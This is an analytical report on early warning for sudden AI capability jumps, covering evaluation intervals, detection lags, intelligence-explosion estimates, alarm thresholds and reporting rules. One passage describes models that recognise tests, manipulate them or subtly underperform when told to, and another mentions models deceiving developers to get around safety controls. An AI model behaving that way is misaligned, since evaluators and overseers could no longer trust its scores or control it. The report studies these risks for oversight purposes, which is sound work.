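The size of the buffer, the test interval and the pace of progress have to fit together. If B is the buffer, G is the growth in effective compute per year, T is the interval between tests and R is the time needed to respond, both in years, then:

T + R ≤ ln B ÷ ln G

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of a doubled pace, in which growth rises from ninefold to 81-fold a year. The table combines these growth rates with the company's old sixfold buffer and assumes the worst case, in which a model is just below the alert level when tested.

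| | Old pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute over six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Time until the model uses up the buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time left at the next test, six months later | 3.8 months | −1.1 months |

At the old pace, testers find the problem almost four months before the model reaches the danger level, but if the pace doubles, the model reaches that level about a month before its next test.

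Testing every three months would leave 1.9 months to respond. To keep the original 3.8 months, the company would have to test about every five weeks, more than five times as often as before, although progress is only twice as fast. It could instead keep the six-month interval and enlarge the buffer from sixfold to 36-fold. But that would trigger warnings for models much further from danger, and Snell and colleagues' predictions extend only fourfold.

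A company may not realise at once that it needs to change its testing schedule, since a doubling in the pace of progress can take two or three months to show up in statistical tests. It would be safer to schedule tests by progress, for example after every doubling of effective compute, with a maximum interval between them. Testing would then automatically become more frequent if progress sped up.

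### Choosing what to calculate from the results

Long tests are expensive, so testers may leave out the hardest tasks. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated how leaving them out affects the warning testers get. The simulated models improved in line with METR's long-run time-horizon trend and took a test every three months from 2025 to 2030. The danger level was a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days.

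A full test included tasks on which the model's chance of success ranged from 10% to 90%. Cost doubled with task length, so the longest tasks used most of the budget. When money was short, the simulated testers dropped these tasks first.

Bova compared two ways of using the results. One estimates the time horizon as METR does, by fitting a curve to success at different task lengths. The other adds up the tasks solved, giving more weight to harder ones, and resembles the pass marks many developers use. The fitted curve detected the crossing on time even with large budget cuts, but the weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late or never, because a model can't earn points for hard tasks that are no longer in the test.

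The result is a good reason to record the difficulty of every task, but it probably overstates how well the fitted curve works. The simulated models' success falls with task length along exactly the kind of curve the method assumes, with the same slope for every model. Bova found that real slopes vary, and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises over part of METR's range. Bova also calculated the delay only for simulations in which detection happened, which makes detection with the weighted score look faster than it is.

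### Why a low score may be wrong

Testers sometimes fail to bring out what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities was low, but such techniques can make a large difference. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time.

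Techniques that don't help a small model may also help a larger one. Wei and colleagues report that prompting a model to reason step by step worked better than ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ calculations or more. A tester who dropped the technique after trying it on smaller models would have underestimated the next generation.

Models can also improve after the test, when someone gives them better tools or trains them further. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound, and Google tries to test models with tools that users are likely to add. The buffer has to cover any gains that the tests miss. If later improvements were equivalent to doubling effective compute, a sixfold buffer would shrink to threefold. At the old pace in the table, the threefold buffer would last exactly six months, leaving no time to respond.

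A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and more effort by the testers may not correct this. Anthropic says it can't guarantee the results of its safety work, partly because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need deeper access to models' internal workings for this reason. OpenAI's lowest risk tier for loss of control already includes models that can, when prompted, tell that they are being tested, and that may subtly underperform when told to. Testers should check whether a model can recognise tests before they check for other capabilities, because once it can, a low score on any other test is weaker evidence of safety.

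Tests also stop being useful when models do too well on them, because a low score on an easy test can show that a model is below the danger level, but a high score doesn't show that it is above. By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and had to rely on more subjective judgements than it wanted. Forethought recommends designing a harder test when models come close to passing the current one. On the benchmark curve used earlier, a score would rise from 50% to 88% in about 11 months at the old pace, or five and a half months at double the pace. At the faster pace, work on a replacement that takes six months to build would have to start before the best model reaches 50% for the new test to be ready by 88%.

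## Estimating how much warning to expect

Even a well-designed capability test rarely shows when a later model will reach a dangerous level of capability. Past jumps give a rough idea of the lead time, because their dates show how long people took to notice them. Four recent jumps left enough evidence to test in hindsight how well they could have been forecast, although one has no clear starting date.

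| Jump | Onset | First public sign | Public recognition | What forecasters had expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress across the industry | About April 2024 | March 2025 | Late 2025 | Time horizons doubling every seven months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Some time before its announcement | 7 April 2026 | The same day | Under 3 index points in two months, not 8 |
| Anthropic's acceleration | About October 2025 | April 2026 | 5 November 2026 | AI speeding up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026 |
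| AI proofs of open problems in mathematics | Unclear | July 2025 | October and November 2026 | No agreed forecast |

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI scores and got the closest fit with a bend at 8 April 2024. Scores rose 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it. Neither the date nor the size of the speed-up is precise. When Epoch repeated the fit on random resamples of its data, the middle 90% of dates ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

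The first public sign of faster growth came in March 2025, when METR's headline finding was that time horizons doubled every seven months, but it noted that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported the faster rate. METR's revised estimates of January 2026 showed a much faster trend, which the same article puts at tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The article expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of companies' computing budgets.

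Epoch AI's analysis used models released up to December 2025, so firm public evidence came about 20 months after the most likely onset. The onset date is uncertain, so the delay could be from 16 to 33 months. Acting on METR's six data points would have gained about nine months, but acting on every hint that weak will raise many false alarms.

### One surprising model, then a trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by a forecaster who had failed to anticipate the jump, estimates from a chart that Mythos Preview scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the index and Opus 4.6 about 153. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months.

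The estimated speedup depended on where the analyst put the bend. With the bend at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic calculated that the pace had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it had risen from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The eight-point gain alone implies a factor of about three. Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend, and the forecaster concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

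The lowest of these figures turned out to be nearly right, since METR's main estimate in November was 1.9. The earlier figure had been public for seven months, but in April nobody had a good reason to prefer it to 4.28 or to a forecast of no lasting change.

A second early sign was Anthropic's staff survey, in which the typical respondent reported getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true fourfold speed-up in researchers' work was very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a true fourfold speed-up would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic's estimate was lower, because it thought doubling the pace of overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than its staff reported. If overall progress depends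 on researchers' output through a simple power law, Anthropic's assumption implies that a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic was confident that human research had produced the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. METR later judged that AI was causing most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. A warning system that tracked only AI-driven progress could therefore have missed the start of the acceleration.

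More signs followed in the autumn. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Later that month, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. METR published its assessment on 5 November, about 13 months after the onset.

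Forecasters were still surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was more surprised by the forecasters' reaction, because people inside the companies had been saying openly that progress was accelerating. His criticism is fair, but companies gain from making their products sound powerful, and outsiders had no way to check their claims.

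### The proofs of autumn 2026

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its problems are hard, but their solutions are already known. Fifteen months later, AI was solving problems that no one had solved before.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply very large numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits. Mathematicians had widely believed that n log n was the best possible, as David Harvey explained in a note on the algorithm. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics, followed in November. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation that had been open since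 the late 1970s (described in Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

This looks like a threshold crossing, in which a skill that had been improving for years became good enough to produce new theorems. The olympiad results were an early sign, but the crossing could not be dated from them. People recognized it quickly because a computer can check a formal proof. A claim that AI has doubled a company's research pace takes months to assess, so the detection delay in mathematics is a poor guide to the delay elsewhere.

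### How much progress a delay misses

A delay in calendar months understates the problem when AI is improving quickly. A better measure is the progress that happens before anyone recognises the jump:

progress missed = pace × delay

Pace is a multiple of the old rate, so pace × delay gives months of progress at the old rate. Observers who assumed the old rate would have expected one month of progress for each month of delay, so the unexpected part is (pace − 1) × delay.

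| Case | Pace | Delay | Progress missed | Unexpected part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide acceleration of 2024 | 1.85 | 20 months | 37 months | 17 months |
| Anthropic's acceleration | 2 | 13 months | 26 months | 13 months |
| Invented case of very fast progress | 10 | 3 months | 30 months | 27 months |

METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 at Anthropic, so the 26 months of progress could be anything from 17 to 39. The invented case involves slightly more missed progress than Anthropic's, although its delay is less than a quarter as long. The shorter delay also leaves less time for protection, since three months is barely enough to hire the people needed, while thirteen is enough to pass some laws or replace a good deal of vulnerable software.

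The formula also gives the longest delay an institution can allow. To miss no more than six months' worth of progress at the old pace, it has to recognise a doubled pace within three months and a tenfold pace within 18 days. Ho and colleagues' statistical test took two to three months in simulations, so it could meet the first deadline but not the second.

### How fast an intelligence explosion could run

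Whether progress could become ten times as fast depends largely on how much AI software improves as research effort grows. Economists call this the returns to research effort and write it as r. If r is 1.4, each doubling of research effort eventually yields 1.4 doublings of software quality.

Today the number of skilled people limits research effort, and companies can't double that number every few months. After full automation, the researchers would be AI systems. Better software would let a company run more of them, or more capable ones, on the same chips, so doubling software quality would double the workforce. If r is above 1, the larger workforce would more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and each doubling would come sooner than the last. If r is 1, the pace would stay constant, and if r is below 1, it would slow.

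Chan and colleagues express this as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r = λ/β. Under full automation, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises over time only if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1.

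Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI research and estimated central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these averages, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31% (2^0.39 ≈ 1.31), so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues calculate that, starting from this rate, the pace would reach ten times today's after about 17 months, when a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

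Their equation also gives the dates in between. The pace reaches m times its starting value after about 19 × (1 − 1/m) months.

| Pace | Months after full automation | Months left until the tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 3 times | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 times | 15.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 17.1 | 0 |

The pace takes more than nine months to double, but less than two months to go from five times its starting level to ten times. If monitors recognised the doubling three months after it happened, they would have about four and a half months before the pace reached ten times its starting level. If recognition took 13 months, as it did with Anthropic's acceleration, it would come five months after that point.

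Multiplying the pace by the delay also underestimates the progress missed if the pace rises during the delay. For the 1.9 months after the pace reached five times the old one, this simple formula gives under 10 months of progress at the old pace, but the equation gives about 13.

### How far to trust the 17 months

The result is sensitive to r. If β stays at 1.01, an r of 1.2 gives 31 months and an r of 1.9 gives under nine months. The uncertainty in each estimate of r is wider than the gap between those two values. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which there would be no lasting acceleration.

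Estimates of r may be too high because computing power grew quickly over the period they cover, and some of the progress that researchers credited to better software may have needed bigger computers. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which could bias the result in either direction.

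If the first doubling took half as long because AI had already sped up research, the 17 months would shrink to between eight and nine. The calculation also leaves out any sudden increase in research labour at the moment of automation, which could be very large. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models produce) a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that would amount to 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for ten times more or fewer.

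The equation leaves out several frictions that could slow the explosion or prevent it:

- **Computing power.** Researchers have to test ideas. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they must, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments.
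- **Data.** By 2028 the supply of internet text may be growing too slowly to support even the current pace. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology may still need slow laboratory work.
- **Training time.** In the 17-month calculation every doubling after the second takes less than the three months that a large training run can need, and the last takes about two weeks. Companies would have to keep improving existing models instead of training each one from scratch, and it is unclear how far that can go.
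- **Hard tasks.** A few jobs that AI can't do could hold up all the others. One theoretical study found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this, but there is little evidence about which tasks will stay difficult.

The model must fail eventually, because it implies infinite progress after 19 months. Researchers have mostly checked such equations against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the table. The 17 months are therefore best treated as a plausible fast case for planning. A slower explosion would give more warning, and there may be no explosion at all.

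### When forecasters expect automation

The 17 months begin only at full automation, so the total warning also depends on when that happens. The AI Futures Project, the group that moved its forecast to 2027 after METR's assessment, uses a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. A company has reached it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Lifland and colleagues reached their date by several routes:

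| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's judgement about what to research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it appears because most of the methods rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures. An error in either source could shift several of the dates together. The February date also moves later if the model has to match an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

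The group's earlier forecasts show how quickly such dates can change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months of new evidence. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. They now infer from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times, but even their most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

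They have not worked out why the model was wrong. An unexpected result like this is a good reason to move the forecast earlier, but also to trust the model less. Its prediction was too low this time, and its next error could be in the other direction.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's estimate that researchers themselves must be working much faster than the overall pace suggests. The argument has three steps:

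1. Capability depends on computing power as well as methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better methods require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour needed by now may be about tenfold.

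Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times with internal models. If the acceleration keeps compounding, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arrive within a year, according to Cotra's naive extrapolation.

The squaring in the second step makes the answer very sensitive to METR's figure. At the low end of METR's range, a pace of 1.3, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of only about 2 to 2.6. Staff estimates only weakly support the higher number, because developers have judged their own speed badly in experiments. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

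Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Patel had also expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but he changed his mind that month, largely because of the progress in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

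In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations must first build useful products, make them safe enough and change how people work. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. This argument is mainly about AI's effects, so it could be right even if Lifland and colleagues are right about capabilities. It is less reassuring about misuse, because criminals don't have to approve and test a new system before relying on it, as hospitals do.

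AI companies' own forecasts have also been too early. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave reasons to doubt this forecast. The date still looks too early, given what Anthropic's researchers told METR about AI's limits in the most important parts of training. But progress since then has been faster than many sceptics expected.

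Planners can prepare for a jump without deciding which of these forecasters is right, because even Erdil's estimate leaves a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years, and some protective measures take longer than that to set up.

### Time before a capability spreads

After a company first builds a model with a dangerous capability, defenders have some more time before an open-weight model matches that capability and attackers can use it without the company's safeguards.

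| Measurement by Epoch AI | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Overall capability in 2025 | 3 months, or about 7 ECI points |
| Overall capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 ECI points |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, compares the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. It measures a different set of skills from the first two, so the table doesn't prove that the lag is growing. The gap in points suggests a longer lag than the gap in months. At 14 points a year, the eight-point gap Epoch AI measured in early 2026 would take almost seven months to close, not four. The difference may arise because the best scores rise in uneven steps. For cyberattacks, six or seven months is the best current estimate, and a cautious planner might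 assume four.

These lags start when a closed model appears in public data. Suppose a company has a model with a new hacking skill in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches the skill in October. Defenders who learn of the skill at release have six months to prepare, but would have nine if the company told them in January. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without making it generally available, so defenders could start preparing before most attackers had access to anything similar.

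Open-weight models could fall further behind if the leading companies sped up. Suppose the leaders double their pace while open-weight developers, seven months behind, continue at the old one. Open-weight models would then need 31 months to reach the level that the leaders reach in 12, a lag of 19 months. The lag would grow much less if open-weight developers also used AI to speed up their research. A longer lag would not help if the danger came from the leading company's own model.

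### Lead time for each kind of jump

Outsiders had no warning of Mythos Preview before its announcement. Anthropic had some, because it must have tested the model internally first, but how much is not public. A competitor's next closed model may also arrive sooner than an open-weight one, so a new skill could spread in less than six months.

The time between an early sign and a threshold crossing has varied widely in past cases. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview and, in its best attempt, completed most stages of the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. In mathematics, about 15 months passed between the olympiad results and the first of the autumn's new results. These intervals are upper limits on the lead time that the early signs could have given, and nobody could have predicted the date of either crossing from the earlier result.

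The estimate for an acceleration is the time until progress is ten times as fast, assuming full automation and the central value of r. If progress stayed at double the old pace, there would be more time to respond. The table gives the time before the jump, or before its worst stage, and does not subtract the time needed to confirm, decide and act.

| Kind of jump | Likely first signal | Plausible lead time | Confidence |
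|---|---|---|---|
| Step | The company's tests of an unfinished model | Weeks to a few months for the company, none for outsiders. Then about 4 to 7 months before open-weight models match it. | Moderate for outsiders and for the spread, low for the company |
| Acceleration | Internal data on research pace, later a bend in public scores | About 4 to 5 months before a tenfold pace if monitors recognise a doubled pace within 3 months. None if recognition takes a year. | Low, because it depends on r and on frictions that nobody has measured well |
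| Threshold crossing | Rising success on simpler tasks or on separate stages | Up to 2 months in one past case and up to 15 in another | Low for the date, moderate that some sign will come first |
| Disclosure | A confidential report, an auditor's finding or a leak | None for outsiders unless someone has to report earlier. Prompt reporting could have given up to 13 months in Anthropic's case. | High that voluntary disclosure can come late, low for the length of the delay |

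## Setting alarm levels and deciding who raises the alarm

Four or five months of lead time help only if somebody acts early, while the evidence is still uncertain. People who build a warning system therefore need to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be for each response and who judges whether it is strong enough.

### The cost-loss rule

A fruit grower who hears a frost forecast can pay to heat the orchard or take the risk. Heating costs C whether or not the frost comes. Without heating, the grower loses fruit worth L with probability p, an expected loss of p × L. Heating is therefore worthwhile when:

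p > C ÷ L

If heating costs $1,000 and saves a $20,000 crop, the grower should heat the orchard whenever the chance of frost is above 5%, even though most of those nights may be frost-free. If heating would save only part of the crop, L is the value of that part.

AI developers and regulators have several precautions to choose from, so they should apply the rule to each step up from one precaution to the next. The figures below are invented. Each row shows what a precaution adds to the one above it.

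| Response | Extra cost | Extra loss avoided | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |
| Restricted use | $50 million | $500 million | 10% |
| Pause | $300 million | $500 million | 60% |

The pause isn't worth its extra cost until 60%, because the cheaper steps alone avoid more than half of the loss for $52 million. It would look worthwhile at 29% if compared with doing nothing, because the three rows together cost $352 million and avoid losses of $1.2 billion.

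The detector from the start of this report catches 90% of jumps and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. After a month without an alarm, the chance of a jump is 0.2%, too low for any of the three responses. After an alarm, the chance is 27%, enough to restrict use but not to pause. If a second, independent detector of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance is 87% and a pause is worthwhile. If the second detector does not, the chance falls to about 4%, and the company can lift the restrictions but should keep monitoring closely.

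With a single alarm level, the company would have to choose between pausing at 27% and doing nothing until 60%. Graded levels let it respond to weak evidence without too much disruption, and give it a reason to collect better evidence.

### Where the rule strains

Nobody can calculate the probability of an intelligence explosion from past frequencies, and good forecasters disagree widely about it. The rule can still narrow their disagreement about what to do. If one forecaster puts the chance at 20% and another at 65%, both should support restricted use, and they disagree only about the pause.

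The rule is harder to apply to very large losses. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a pause could avoid a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, it would be worth $300 million at a three-in-a-million chance of that loss. No forecaster can tell three in a million from three in ten thousand, so following the rule would mean pausing at almost any reading. For the worst outcomes, it is more practical to tie alarm levels to capabilities that testers can check, and to admit that the choice of level is a judgement.

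A pause may also prevent less of the loss than it seems to. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. This argument serves the company's interests, but a pause by one of several competitors does prevent less harm than a pause by all of them.

A precaution often protects people other than those who pay for it. If a company would bear only a tenth of the loss in the table, restricting use would cost it $50 million and save it $50 million if the jump happened. It would restrict use only if it was certain of the jump, whereas society as a whole would want it to do so at a probability of 10%. A company that applies the rule honestly to its own accounts will therefore raise the alarm too late.

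### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration

The best-documented alarm level in AI is Anthropic's threshold for automated research. It covers AI that can replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic currently tests for it only in AI research. During 2026, the company worded its test for dramatic acceleration three different ways.

| Version | Progress must be twice as fast as | Other conditions |
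|---|---|---|
| February | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | A model could bring this about |
| April | The pace expected without significant help from AI | AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend could lead to more acceleration |
| July | Both that pace and the fastest extended pace seen without such help | AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to more acceleration |

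In April, Anthropic also added a second way to cross the threshold, which is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In July it explained that it would not count a steady or slowing pace as a crossing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of self-reinforcing improvement, and acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

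The July wording took effect a week before the cut-off date of Anthropic's next risk report, which appeared on 14 August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", although its private central estimate was just below two. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so with noticeably less conviction, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

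According to Cotra, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders by early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning level is supposed to lie below the danger level. A day later, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

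### Why the readings differed

Within twelve weeks, people had described the same threshold as not yet reached, perhaps about to be reached, plausibly crossed in July and apparently already crossed. Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. METR's central figures are a doubled pace of progress, with 80% of the increase due to AI. They imply that progress was only 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution (2 ÷ 1.2). Read literally, the April and July versions require a factor of two, so the central figures fall short. If the pace had tripled with the same share due to AI, which would not have surprised METR, the factor would be 2.1 and the condition would be met.

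Cotra instead compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and counts a doubling as enough. The February version would have been much easier to meet. The industry's pace had nearly doubled in 2024, so another doubling at Anthropic would make progress more than three times as fast as in the earlier period. The threshold also doesn't specify an index for measuring progress.

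None of this shows that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid an alarm. The company published every version with a list of changes, and the February wording had a flaw, since faster progress from human work alone could come close to meeting its speed test. But a threshold isn't a reliable alarm if it changes while the measurement is approaching it. A company that needs to correct the wording should apply the old version alongside the new one for at least a year and publish both results.

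METR's uncertainty interval for the growth of Anthropic's capability scores, 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, also included the threshold of two. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal around the main estimate of 1.9, the chance that the true figure was two or more is about 40%. Saying the figure is "not yet two" leaves out that chance. In the invented example above, 40% would justify restricted use but not a pause.

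OpenAI avoided this problem with its Astra model in August by treating the threshold as crossed when it could not rule that out. It also paused parts of Astra's development, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Under the same rule, Anthropic would have had to raise the alarm in August at the latest. The rule produces more false alarms, so it suits an early alarm level that requires only a small response. Anthropic says in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures "may be sensible", but doesn't define any for automated research.

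Anthropic also judges its own risk assessments, with its chief executive and responsible scaling officer making the final decision on whether each one is adequate. The policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but the scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of its founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless AI improves itself. If that reading is right, the progress that should set off the alarm is also central to Anthropic's business plan.

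Self-reporting can still reveal uncomfortable facts. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. But a company that admits a past mistake may hesitate to announce a threshold crossing that would slow its work.

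### Who could raise the alarm

| Who | Access | Incentives | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | An alarm may delay products and attract lawsuits | Complete |
| Embedded evaluators | Broad, but only with permission | They need a reputation for candour, and they need to keep their access | They can share conclusions, but the company can redact evidence |
| A government body | Whatever companies volunteer or the law compels | Public safety, but also rivalry with other countries | Broad, though trade secrets and security limit it |
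| Whistleblowers | Whatever their job lets them see | Conscience on one side, career and shares on the other | The law protects some reports to officials, but publishing secrets is risky |

Embedded evaluators work inside a company without being employed by it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had been given access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

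These terms are better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't do so or redact anything. For METR's November assessment, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Evaluators should negotiate redaction rights with the worst possible finding in mind, because those rights matter little when the findings are harmless.

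Evaluators also take time. Anthropic's August report covered the situation up to 15 July, and METR published its review 113 days after that date. If the pace of AI progress doubled, 113 days would bring as much progress as more than seven months did before. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. It also requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but the time taken to reach that decision doesn't count toward the 30 days.

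A government body could use legal powers that an evaluator lacks. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted evidence. A subpoena can obtain documents about one known problem, but a warning system needs the same figures every month. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence about automated AI research currently comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

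Whistleblowers are the last resort for raising the alarm. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, including to someone outside the scaling officer's chain of command, and its non-disparagement agreements can't stop people from raising safety concerns. But if an employee thinks the pace has doubled and the chief executive thinks it hasn't, that disagreement isn't a breach. In July Anthropic also reduced the number of staff who must receive the fully unredacted risk report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It did this to protect sensitive information, which is understandable, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

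The best arrangement would let any one of the four trigger closer monitoring, but require confirmation from someone who doesn't work for the company before restrictions or a pause. Evaluators should be able to send their full evidence to a government body in confidence without asking the company first. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors would then justify keeping details from the public, but not from the government.

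### What companies must report

The main reporting rules deal mostly with incidents or with models that are about to be released.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | The state's new AI oversight office | 72 hours |
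| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US voluntary framework | A planned release of a top model | The federal government | Access up to 30 days before release |

Critical incidents under SB 53 include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls outside a test. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A sudden large improvement in a model's research ability is not in itself an incident, so it doesn't trigger SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline or New York's 72-hour one.

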